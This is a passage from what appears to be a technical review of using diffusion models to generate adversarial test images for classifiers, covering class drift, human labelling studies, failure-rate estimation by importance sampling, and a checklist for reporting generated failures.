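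Yu and colleagues also ran AdvDiff's released code and measured an error rate of 12.5% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with the 99.8% that Dai and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues saved the images before testing them, which can erase a faint perturbation.

AdvDiff's result on digits appears to be the only count of how often the true class changes under a method that steers each sampling step with a classifier's gradient. There seems to be no such count for AdvDiff on ImageNet, for AdvDiffuser, DPAC, NatADiff or VENOM, or for DiffAttack and ACA, which search for a latent. Collins and colleagues inspected NatADiff's images and saw the class change at high values of $\mu$, but gave no rate.

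### Pixel changes and latent changes compared

Riccio and Tonella compared five generators of test images, none of which used a diffusion model. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad changes the latent of a generative model, Feature Perturbations changes the internal features of a GAN, and DeepJanus moves the control points of a vector drawing. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each digit dataset, starting from images of the digit 5, and 20 for ImageNet, starting from images of the class "pizza".

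Two crowdworkers independently labelled each image, 220 people in all. For a digit, they chose one of the ten classes or an option for "not a digit". For ImageNet, they chose between "pizza", the label that the classifier had given, another real-world object, and no real-world object. Riccio and Tonella left out images when the two workers disagreed about validity. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of valid images and the second is the share of those valid images that kept their class:

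| Generator | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | ImageNet "pizza" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

A valid image does not always keep its true class. Nearly all of the house-number images Sinvad generated were valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. The rest were convincing pictures of other digits, and the classifier may well have labelled many of them correctly.

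On handwritten digits, the generators that altered pixels or control points kept the class far more often than those that altered a generative model. This pattern is weaker for house numbers. DLFuzz makes only small pixel changes, yet half of its valid house numbers lost their label. Some of the original photographs may already have been hard to read, because they are small and often include parts of neighbouring digits. Without labels for the unaltered photographs, the study cannot distinguish this problem from drift.

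### The count with 364 assessors

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to diffusion models. It compared a GAN, a diffusion model (Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned for each dataset) and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress images into latents and rebuild them. The five tasks were handwritten digits, house numbers, the ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza".

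The search for errors was evolutionary and used no gradients. For each of 100 starting latents per generator and task, it worked as follows:

1. Generate an image from the latent. Continue only if the classifier gives it the intended label.
2. Make 25 copies of the latent with a little random noise added to each.
3. Generate an image from every copy and compute the classifier's probability for the intended class minus its highest probability for any other class.
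4. If the lowest value is negative, the classifier has made an error. Return that image and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the ten latents with the lowest values. Fill the remaining places with new latents, each made by joining the first part of one survivor to the last part of another and adding noise. Return to step 3, for at most 250 rounds.

Maryam and colleagues ran every search at two starting noise levels, 0.01% and 0.1% of the range of values in the latents. The noise doubled after any round that brought no improvement.

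Two crowdworkers then labelled each misclassified image, and 364 people took part in total. For the first three tasks, they chose one of the ten classes or "invalid". For ImageNet, they chose from the intended class, the eight classes the classifier predicted most often, another real-world object, and no real-world object. An image counted as valid only if both workers considered it valid.

Each cell below gives the number of misclassified images, then how many of those were valid, then how many of the valid ones kept the intended class. The last column is the share of the diffusion model's misclassified images that were valid and kept their class:

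| Task | Starting noise | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model | Diffusion: class kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | small | 4, 2, 2 | 8, 6, 5 | 44, 20, 6 | 14% |
| Handwritten digits | large | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 | 14% |
| House numbers | small | 33, 17, 7 | 36, 11, 5 | 66, 26, 15 | 23% |
| House numbers | large | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | small | 32, 17, 5 | 46, 21, 4 | 78, 47, 29 | 37% |
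| CIFAR-10 | large | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 | 43% |
| Teddy bear | small | 14, 11, 9 | 85, 63, 23 | 86, 79, 39 | 45% |
| Teddy bear | large | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 | 53% |
| Pizza | small | 25, 23, 21 | 87, 77, 36 | 71, 70, 65 | 92% |
| Pizza | large | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 | 86% |

Across all ten experiments, 316 of the diffusion model's 774 misclassified images (41%) were valid and kept their class. The share was 29% for the GAN and 33% for the VAE.

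The correction lowers some rates much more than others. With a large starting noise, the diffusion search found a misclassification for every house number it started from, but the real failure rate was only 4%. For handwritten digits with a small starting noise, the success rate was 51% and the real failure rate was 7%. For "pizza", the rate fell only from 97% to 89%.

Because of such differences, no single drift rate applies to diffusion models in general. The rate varies widely even between the two ImageNet classes. Almost all of the misclassified teddy bears were valid, but only about half of the valid ones kept their class, compared with around 90% for pizza. (One passage in the paper gives the lower figure for pizza, but the results table lists it under "teddy bear".) Both objects are easy to recognise, so the results may not extend to classes such as dog breeds.

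The diffusion model did well on the more complex photographs but badly on handwritten digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that this was because it was originally trained on colour pictures. On CIFAR-10 with a large starting noise, it produced 37 valid images that kept their class, compared with five from the GAN. Maryam and colleagues report an advantage of up to 32 times, but the ratio between these counts is about seven.

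Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger changes to the latent reduce validity or label preservation overall. The house-number images made by the diffusion model were an exception. Of the misclassified images, 15 of 66 kept their class when the starting noise was small, but only 4 of 95 did when it was large.

Two features of the experiment may have increased drift. The first images used a classifier-free guidance scale of 3.5, but the search used 1.4, which ties the picture less closely to its prompt. The same latent can produce different pictures at the two scales, so some images may have changed before the search altered anything. The search also stopped as soon as the classifier's label changed, and pictures at that point are likely to look ambiguous if the classifier's boundary is close to the one people would draw.

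The labelling method may also have increased the apparent drift. If the two workers disagreed about whether an image was valid, it counted against the generator, even if it was only blurry. The published counts do not separate images that clearly show another class from images on which the workers disagreed about the class.

Gradient guidance could change the true class more or less often than this search does. An ordinary classifier's gradient often adds invisible noise, which leaves the true class unchanged, whereas random changes to a latent mostly alter visible content. But guidance can also keep pushing the image towards the wrong class after the classifier has changed its label. The 41% shows that drift can be common in images from a diffusion model, but it is not an estimate for AdvDiff or NatADiff.

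The answer options given to workers matter too. Riccio and Tonella found that all 20 pizza images from Feature Perturbations kept their class, while fewer than half of the GAN pizza images did in the later study. Both sets of images came from BigGAN on ImageNet. The methods changed different parts of the network and the sample sizes differed, but the later study also offered workers eight specific alternatives to "pizza" instead of one.

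### Why precision and recall cannot count drift

Dai and colleagues say that changes in the true class of generated images can be detected from precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall close to real images in a network's feature space, and recall is the share of real images that fall close to generated ones. Low precision means that many generated images look unlike any of the real ones, and low recall means that the generator misses part of the variety in the real images.

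Precision and recall cannot count flipped labels because, like FID, they are computed without the requested labels. Suppose a researcher asks for 100 wolves and 100 huskies, and the generator draws a husky for every wolf and a wolf for every husky. Every image's true class differs from the requested one, but the set contains the same kinds of picture, in the same numbers, as the set from a generator that makes no mistakes. Both sets therefore have the same precision and recall.

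Even if the drift goes in only one direction, the scores may hardly change. When 30 of the wolves become huskies, the set has 70 wolves and 130 huskies. Precision stays high because all the images look real. Recall stays high as long as the remaining wolves cover most of the variety among real wolves.

Computing the scores separately for each class might not distinguish drift from a successful attack. If images requested as wolves were compared with photographs of wolves, an image that had drifted into showing a husky might fall outside the region of real wolves and lower the precision. But an image that still showed a wolf could also fall outside that region and lower the precision, because an attack that makes one classifier label a wolf as a husky may shift the features of a similar network in the same direction.

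The claim is more plausible if the scores are treated as a warning sign. A generator that produces distorted images will often have low precision and may also lose the intended class more often. The scores can then fall as more images change class, but we cannot tell from them how many did.

### Overlapping classes in ImageNet

Human labels are harder to interpret when two classes cover the same object. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and both "laptop" and "notebook" (the computer). For many pictures, both names in such a pair are correct, although Riccio and Tonella describe the classes as non-overlapping.

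Overlapping classes can create false successes. If a generator draws a notebook computer and the classifier answers "laptop", the attack counts as successful even though the answer is reasonable. If people confirm that the picture shows a notebook, the corrected failure rate includes it too. To exclude these cases, researchers also have to check whether the classifier's label fits the picture.

They can also create false drift. A labeller who must choose one name for the same picture may choose "laptop", and the study would then record a change of class even though the attack had changed nothing that people can see.

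Attacks that target a similar class are especially prone to this problem. The similar-target version of NatADiff could easily select the other class in such a pair, so some of its high success rate may come from counting correct labels as errors.

When the two labels are closely related animals, only one is correct, but many people cannot tell which. Crowdworkers who guess between two dog breeds will disagree or choose the wrong breed even for real photographs. People checking these labels need to know the classes or have example photographs for comparison.

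### Checking labels and preserving the class

The most dependable check is to have people name the object in a random sample of the successful images, without telling them the intended class. If 70% of the sampled images have kept their class, the margin of error is about nine percentage points with 100 images and about 4.5 with 400. The survey should also include unguided images from the same generator, to show how much drift and disagreement exist without an attack.

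*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a similar control for pixel-bounded attacks. Three members of the research group labelled 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled a classifier, and the clean version of each. They also rated their confidence in every label, which helps separate images that are hard to identify from images that clearly show another class.

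Automatic validators need less labour but usually measure something narrower. Riccio and Tonella tested two that check whether a VAE trained on the original dataset can reconstruct a new image well. Both accepted all the house-number images that Sinvad generated, even though 91% of those that people considered valid had lost their class.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, in *DEEPNAQQAL*, trained a validator directly on people's judgements. They took an existing image classifier, replaced its final part with one that answers "valid" or "invalid", and trained only the new part. The images came from the five generators that Riccio and Tonella had studied, with an enlarged set of 480 for ImageNet. The table shows how often DeepNaqqal and two alternatives agreed with people. SelfOracle is one of the VAE-based validators, and GPT-5.1 received a written description of validity:

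| Validator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |

The ImageNet result is less impressive than it looks. SelfOracle had accepted every ImageNet picture in the earlier study, so SelfOracle's 93.9% suggests that most of the test images were valid and that a validator could score well by accepting everything. DeepNaqqal's training images also included none from a diffusion model. More importantly, DeepNaqqal judges only validity, so it should accept a clear picture of a husky when the intended class was a wolf.

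Yu and colleagues instead try to preserve the class during generation. Their method, RiskyDiff, uses a diffusion model that receives both the name of the class and an image embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a picture. It draws the embedding from a distribution fitted to real images of the intended class. A small network first selects embeddings that are likely to lead to errors. During sampling, the method then follows the gradient of

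$$\hat{S} = \ell\big(f(\hat{x}), y\big) + \lambda\, h(\hat{x})\cdot y_{\text{text}},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the estimate of the finished image and $\ell$ is the classifier's loss on the intended class $y$. The second term measures how well the image matches the name of the class according to CLIP, with $h(\hat{x})$ and $y_{\text{text}}$ as CLIP's embeddings of the image and the name. The first term pushes towards an error, and the second pulls towards the intended class.

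Raising $\lambda$ strengthens the pull. In tests with ResNet-50 on NICO++, the error rate fell from 41.3% at $\lambda = 0$ to 40.2% at the chosen value of 0.0001, 27.5% at 0.01 and 15.9% at 0.1. These figures do not separate drifted images from real failures among the errors that disappeared. Raising the guidance scale from 10 to 50 instead increased the error rate from 40.2% to 73.8%, but the appendix to *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* reports that many more images lost their class above a scale of 20.

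Yu and colleagues base that observation on their own inspection and give no count. The CLIP term is not an independent check, because the diffusion model already takes CLIP embeddings as input. If CLIP misclassifies a young tiger as a cat, both the generator and the added term can fail to rule out the picture.

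## When a generated error is a valid test failure

Human labels can establish that a generated picture shows a mushroom and that the classifier got it wrong. Whether the error matters depends on how people will use the classifier. If someone may deliberately try to cause errors, even one such picture can matter. Otherwise, it matters only if the classifier is likely to receive similar pictures in use.

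### One picture can break a defence

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that applies the security reading strictly. A defender publishes a classifier that answers "bird" or "bicycle", or declines to answer. Attackers get the full code and weights and may submit any image. An attacker breaks the defence if the classifier confidently answers "bicycle" for an image that every human judge agrees clearly shows a bird. To win the main prize, a defence must go 90 days without such an error.

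The case for such a strict rule is that an attacker chooses what the classifier sees. Even if an error affects only one ordinary photograph in a billion, its rarity offers no protection once the attacker has found an image that triggers it, because they can submit that image as often as they like.

The contest does not count an image if the judges disagree about it, and defenders may appeal against the judges' decision. The classifier may decline to answer on any adversarial image, provided that it declines on no more than 20% of a set of ordinary images. Attack success rates on ImageNet usually do not allow for declining. They count an error even if the classifier gave its top label a low probability, although a cautious system could have rejected the image.

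Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what real attackers need. They distinguished five situations by what the attacker may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| a given image, changed so little that nobody can see it | they found no convincing one |
| a given image, changed in any way that preserves its content | a pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
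| anything that looks like an ordinary input | a disguise that has to fool a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards |
| anything with the required content | spam, which has to deliver its advertisement |
| anything at all | an input that unlocks a stolen phone |

Fenaux and Kerschbaum note that research has since moved from the first two situations towards the next two. AdvDiff and NatADiff fit the fourth, because they may generate any image that shows a mushroom. DiffAttack and ACA, which alter a photograph, are closer to the second.

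Class drift also hurts many of these attackers. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter gains nothing if the picture no longer shows the forbidden content. The phone thief is an exception because nobody looks at the image and only the classifier's output matters.

There are usually easier ways to cause an error than using a diffusion model. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. ResNet-50 mislabelled 5.3% of the unaltered photographs in the NatADiff experiments, so an attacker would need about 19 attempts on average. Gilmer and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier that no attempted pixel change within its design limit had fooled. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, and for half of the digits the classifier made an error within six tries. They also point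 out that knocking over a stop sign is easier than designing a subtle sticker for it.

A generated image can prove that a breach is possible without showing that anyone would attack this way. The case for using guidance is stronger when the classifier rarely errs, or when the attacker needs a specific wrong label on specific content.

### Failures that could occur in use

Riccio and Tonella compare an image classifier with a square-root function. The function can reject a negative number, and nobody counts the rejection as a fault. The classifier has no similar check, so a software tester has to decide which inputs are fair. For the tester, an error counts as a test failure if the image is valid, keeps its intended class and could occur in use.

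The last condition rules out many pictures that people label easily. Riccio and Tonella consider small pixel perturbations more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because cameras rarely produce such patterns unless they malfunction. Maryam and colleagues also want test images to reflect real operating conditions.

*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines an "operational" adversarial example as one that the classifier has a relatively high chance of meeting in future use. These are a subset of natural examples, some of which show realistic but extremely rare scenes. The paper cites a study of traditional software in which about a third of the bugs would have taken 5,000 years of normal use to appear. A team with a limited budget should not spend it on errors this rare.

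To find operational examples, Zhao and colleagues propose a cycle:

1. Estimate the operational distribution, which describes the images the classifier will meet and how often. Training data may be a poor guide, because people often collect similar numbers of images for every class.
2. Choose starting images that are common in use and that the classifier is likely to get wrong.
3. Search around each one for errors, using the classifier's gradient and a measure of naturalness.
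4. Retrain the classifier on the errors.
5. Estimate its reliability in use, and start again if it is too low.

Nobody can estimate the probability of every individual image, so the plan divides the images into small regions and estimates how common each region is. Within a region, it uses each image's naturalness as a proxy for its probability. The 2021 paper sets out this plan but reports no experiments. It also excludes deliberate attackers, whose behaviour Zhao and colleagues consider too hard to describe as a distribution.

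A tester has to consider how much harm an error would do as well as how often it will occur. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system wrongly predicts, with high confidence, that nobody is in front of it. Such an error deserves attention even if it is very rare.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, argues in it that both readings apply to most real systems, because attackers are present some of the time. He considers the frequency of errors most important for ordinary use. For security, it also matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The paper reproduces a comparison in which a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

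### Existence, frequency and weakness

A generated picture can support three claims of increasing scope. The narrowest is an existence claim, that the classifier gets some valid picture wrong. A single picture with a well-checked label proves it. This is often a modest result. In earlier work cited by Gilmer and colleagues, an attacker could reliably find errors on one synthetic dataset even when the classifier failed on fewer than one in 100 million test inputs.

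A frequency claim states how often such errors will occur. It requires information about the operational distribution, which the picture does not contain.

A tester may claim that a classifier handles one kind of image badly, such as wolves on snow. One misclassified picture of a wolf on snow cannot establish this, because the error may come from the animal's pose, the lighting or an invisible pattern. The tester needs many images of wolves on snow that differ in other respects, and comparable images of wolves on grass. If the error rate is much higher on snow, the claim is credible.

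A prompt can describe a classifier's weakness too broadly. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) searches for weaknesses by varying attributes in a text prompt, for example "a green van with a mountain background". One error it found was on pictures generated from a prompt for old African men with long hair. The pictures resembled one another and did not represent the whole group, so the weakness probably applied to a narrower group than the prompt described.

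### Why a 99% success rate does not give a failure rate

Consider a hypothetical classifier that recognises every wolf except those on snow, which it calls huskies. An attack guides a generator towards "husky", and 99% of its pictures show a wolf on snow. Two nature reserves use this classifier:

| Kind of picture | Classifier's label | Share of attack's pictures | Share of photographs, forest reserve | Share of photographs, mountain reserve |
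|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf without snow | wolf | 1% | 99.9% | 60% |
| wolf on snow | husky | 99% | 0.1% | 40% |
| **Misclassified** | | **99%** | **0.1%** | **40%** |

The classifier and the attack are the same in both places, yet the failure rate is 400 times higher in the mountains. Neither figure can be calculated from the 99% alone.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image in use and $q(x)$ its probability under the attack. The success rate is an average over $q$, while the failure rate is an average over $p$. *Importance sampling*, also known as likelihood weighting in a simple form, converts one into the other:

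$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x)\ne O(x)]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}[f(x)\ne O(x)]\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

In the forest, a wolf on snow has a weight of $0.001/0.99 \approx 0.00101$. Such wolves make up 99% of the attack's pictures, so the estimate is $0.99 \times 0.00101 = 0.001$, the correct failure rate. In the mountains the weight is $0.4/0.99 \approx 0.404$, and the estimate is 0.4.

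The method is attractive because counting rare failures directly takes many samples. With $n$ independent photographs, the relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{nP_{\text{fail}}}$. A failure rate of $10^{-r}$ therefore requires about $10^{r+2}$ samples for an error of 10%, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes. The forest reserve would need 100,000 labelled photographs. Engineers who test vehicles and aircraft face much lower failure rates. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes how they make failures more likely in simulation and then weight the results. Image tests would have to do something similar.

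### What likelihood weighting requires

The first requirement is a model of $p$, which *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) calls the operational likelihood model. An engineer can write one down for a few measurable conditions, such as the angle and distance of an approach to a runway. Writing one for photographs would require knowing how often every kind of scene occurs in front of the camera.

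The attack's distribution $q$ is also unknown. AdvDiff corrects its starting noise between passes and returns only successful images, while NatADiff strengthens its guidance after each failed attempt. Both procedures change the distribution of the output images.

For a simpler attack that only shifts the mean of each noisy sampling step, one can calculate how much more likely guidance made a given sequence of steps. This gives weights relative to the unguided generator, and so an estimate of the failure rate on the generator's own images. But the weights vary enormously. Take the shift from the one-step example earlier, which was 0.28 times the standard deviation of the noise. If guidance shifts $d$ independent values by this much, the mean squared weight is

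$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(p/q)^2\big] = e^{0.28^2 d},$$

which is about 2,500 for $d = 100$ and $10^{34}$ for $d = 1{,}000$. A few images with huge weights would then dominate the estimate, unless the weights happened to be nearly equal across the failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that the variance grows roughly exponentially with dimension, although a well-designed $q$ can reduce it.

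The best possible $q$ is the failure distribution, which contains only failures, in the same relative proportions as in use. However, every image drawn from it would have a weight of exactly $P_{\text{fail}}$, so calculating the weights would require already knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$, the quantity being estimated. AdvDiff's stated target resembles this distribution, with a generator in place of real photographs.

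A common way around unknown constants is to divide by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\ne O(x_i)]}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

This version needs correctly labelled images as well as failures. Suppose the forest reserve draws 100 pictures from the attack and one shows a wolf without snow. That picture has a weight of 99.9, and the estimate is 0.1%. A draw of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such picture, in which case the estimate is 100%. An attack that discards its unsuccessful pictures would always give an estimate of 100%.

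The attack must also be able to generate every kind of failure. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states this as the condition that $q$ must cover the whole failure region. If a generator never draws raindrops on the lens, weighting its samples cannot recover the errors that raindrops cause. Strong guidance can cause the opposite problem by producing samples outside the original data distribution, as *What does guidance do?* reports. An image that could never occur in use has $p(x) = 0$ and contributes nothing to the estimate, even if the classifier is confidently wrong about it.

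Even good generated images may differ from photographs in ways that people miss. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), neural networks consistently distinguished real images from those of leading diffusion models, using any part of an image. A tester therefore cannot usefully compare $p$ and $q$ pixel by pixel, but can compare them over broad categories such as species, background and lighting, as in the wolf example. This adds the assumption that within each category the classifier fails equally often on generated images and on photographs, which can be tested only with photographs.

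### Which reading hidden noise and visible features serve

If guidance has added only hidden noise, the picture usually keeps its true class, so it meets the main condition for counting as a security failure. The attacker must still deliver the exact file to the classifier, because saving, resizing or photographing the picture can destroy the noise. Noise made for one classifier also may not work on another. These obstacles may be small for a service that accepts uploaded files and uses a publicly available classifier.

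The same picture is poor evidence when the error is treated as a test failure. The scene may be common, but the classifier would probably label it correctly without the adversarial noise, and ordinary cameras do not add noise computed from a classifier's gradient. Generating a picture from the same starting noise without adversarial guidance can show whether the classifier would have been right. If it labels the unguided picture correctly and people see no difference between the two pictures, the error shows that the classifier is sensitive to small patterns, but not how well it recognizes mushrooms or wolves.

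Visible features of a wrong class are more useful to a tester than a faint pattern, because they suggest a cue that can also occur in photographs. If a shadow makes the classifier label a snail "cockroach", the image is a valid failure if people still see a snail and snails cast such shadows. Visible features also help an attacker who can't inspect the target classifier, because they survive cropping and compression better.

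The more features of the wrong class a picture contains, the more likely people are to disagree about its class. Under the rules of Brown and colleagues, a single dissenting judge excludes a picture, so some of NatADiff's most transferable pictures might be excluded.

### Transfer as evidence of a shared weakness

An image that fools several classifiers may do so through a misleading cue that they all rely on. This is plausible for NatADiff, whose joint prompt adds features of the wrong class without using any classifier's gradient. Collins and colleagues suggest that attacks aimed at similar classes can identify a classifier's "weak spots".

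The other possible explanations are that the picture has changed class or is so badly damaged that the classifiers have little to recognise. Collins and colleagues blamed artefacts for the inflated success rate of their random-target ViT-H images.

Suppose that 20% of an attack's successful pictures have changed class. A second classifier gives a label other than the intended one to 95% of these and to 30% of the rest. The measured transfer rate is

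$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 43\%,$$

and 44% of the apparent transfers come from pictures that changed class. Calculated only over pictures that kept their class, the rate is 30%.

The classifiers' labels can help separate the explanations. If the labels scatter over many classes with low confidence, the image is probably damaged. If most classifiers return the same wrong label, they may share a cue or the picture may show that class, and people have to decide which. Agreement among eight ImageNet classifiers is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because they learned from the same or similar photographs and may have picked up the same accidental patterns in them.

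### From generated images to real photographs

A more convincing test of a weakness is to look for the same error on photographs that nobody has altered. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, did this for a CLIP classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose name best matches it. They searched for pictures on which CLIP and a conventional ImageNet classifier disagreed most. For a class $y$, the search maximised

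$$p_{\text{CLIP}}(y \mid x) - p_{\text{conv}}(y \mid x)$$

by adjusting the diffusion model's starting noise and its text embeddings at every step. It turned up stone bridges that CLIP called "steel arch bridge", waffles that it called "waffle iron", and a bar in outer space that it called "space bar". The errors suggest that CLIP responds to parts of a class name.

Augustin and colleagues then retrieved real pictures of arch bridges, waffles and similar subjects from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and found the same errors. In the ImageNet validation set, CLIP labelled 7 of the 50 "viaduct" photographs (14%) as "steel arch bridge". Seven pictures are enough to confirm the error but give only a rough estimate of its rate.

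The examples differ in how well they meet the testing criteria. A stone arch bridge is a viaduct, which is on ImageNet's list of classes, so CLIP's answer is wrong. Waffles are not on the list, so no label on it is correct for them. That error still matters to someone who uses the classifier on pictures from the web, where waffles will appear.

Augustin and colleagues also tested suspected cues directly. Starting from photographs of a fireboat and an alligator, they strengthened a feature that earlier work had linked to the class "great white shark". This changed the surface of the water, and the classifier then classified both images as "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark was. This is good evidence of a specific weakness, because the main object stayed the same while the cue changed.

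The same group applied the idea on a much larger scale to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for images in which a model reports an object that is not there. For each of 380 objects, the method works as follows:

1. Ask a language model for 50 scenes that might mislead the vision-language model, without mentioning the object.
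2. Generate an image of each scene and adjust the generator's text input to minimise $-\log p(\text{"Yes"}) - \log(1 - p_{\text{det}})$. The first term rewards a "yes" to the question whether the object is visible. The second uses a separate object detector to keep the object out of the picture.
3. For each generated image, retrieve the 20 most similar real images from a web collection. Keep those where the model answers "yes" and the detector finds no object.
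4. Retrieve 50 neighbours of each remaining image, check them in the same way, and group the successful ones into clusters.

For the model PaliGemma, this search found about 222,000 real images in 3,895 clusters. Using the 50 written descriptions directly as search queries found about 99,000 images in 1,892 clusters, so optimising the pictures against the model helped. Some errors would have been hard to guess. For example, PaliGemma falsely detected a leopard in photographs of beads, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern.

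A person checked ten random images for each object. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and 7.8% were ambiguous, so most of the reported errors were real. When the question was rephrased in eleven ways, PaliGemma still answered "yes" on an average of 71.6% of the images, but on only 31% when the question resembled one from its training.

In this design, the generated image is used only as a search query. If it contains an artefact, or shows the object after all, it may lead to a poor search, but it can't produce a false failure, because only real images are counted. The large totals do not give a failure rate, because Augustin and colleagues searched for errors, and the images in a web collection are not distributed like those that any particular product receives in use.

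A weakness found with generated images may be real even if no photograph in the collection shows it, since the collection may contain too few similar scenes. The weakness then remains a hypothesis that someone could test by taking new photographs.

### Retraining on generated errors

Retraining can also link generated errors to real ones. If an attack's pictures improve a classifier's accuracy by more than ordinary generated pictures do, the errors probably had something in common with real mistakes. The retraining tests in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* allow this comparison. These are the results for ResNet-50, as percentages of correctly labelled test images. "Familiar" images come from the styles or surroundings used in training, and "new" images come from others:

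| Test images | No added pictures | Ordinary generated | AdvDiffuser | AdvDiff | RiskyDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 79.7 |
| PACS, familiar | 93.7 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 95.8 |
| PACS, new | 77.7 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 81.4 |
| NICO++, familiar | 82.9 | 83.3 | 81.5 | 80.1 | 85.1 |
| NICO++, new | 69.6 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 69.7 | 71.5 |

RiskyDiff's pictures gave the best result in every row. On CIFAR-100, ordinary generated pictures gave most of the same gain, so the classifier's errors contributed little there. The advantage was larger on PACS and NICO++. Part of it may come from validation photographs, which RiskyDiff uses to choose its image embeddings but AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser do not use.

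Yu and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses with AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser to wrong labels. This fits the results on the familiar NICO++ images, where ordinary generated pictures raised accuracy slightly and the two attacks lowered it, though results varied by about two points between repeated runs. But on the new PACS images, ordinary generated pictures lowered accuracy just as much as the attacks did, so something else about generated images must have caused at least part of that loss.

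Training on real images avoids many of these problems. As a proof of concept, *DASH* retrained PaliGemma on up to 200 of the misleading web images per object, plus 400 images that did contain the object. Accuracy on a separate, human-checked set of misleading images rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. Scores fell slightly elsewhere, including from 87.2% to 86.4% on an older test of the same kind of error and from 70.4% to 69.5% on general questions about images.

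If retraining on the generated images improves the classifier, that is evidence that the images were useful, but it does not show that each one is a valid test failure. Training data can help on average even if a tenth of its labels are wrong, but a reported failure is invalid if its image is mislabeled.

### A checklist for reporting a generated failure

1. State whether the claim is that an error exists, that it is frequent or that the classifier has a particular weakness, and whether the concern is an attacker or ordinary use.
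2. Publish the saved image file, with the label and confidence that the classifier gives to that file.
3. Have several people label the image without knowing the intended class. Let them answer "ambiguous" or "none of these", and check whether the classifier's label is also defensible.
4. Describe the generator, prompt, surrogate classifier and guidance scale, and give the number of attempts, including the discarded ones.
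5. Show the picture that the same starting noise produces without adversarial guidance, and the classifier's label for it.
6. For a security claim, say what the attacker must know and be able to submit, and compare the effort with simply trying ordinary photographs.
7. For a claim about ordinary use, show that such scenes occur, preferably with unaltered photographs that cause the same error.
8. Base any failure rate on a labelled sample from the operational distribution, or publish the weights and the assumptions behind them.
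9. For a claimed weakness, compare error rates with and without the suspected cue, and calculate transfer only over images that have kept their class.
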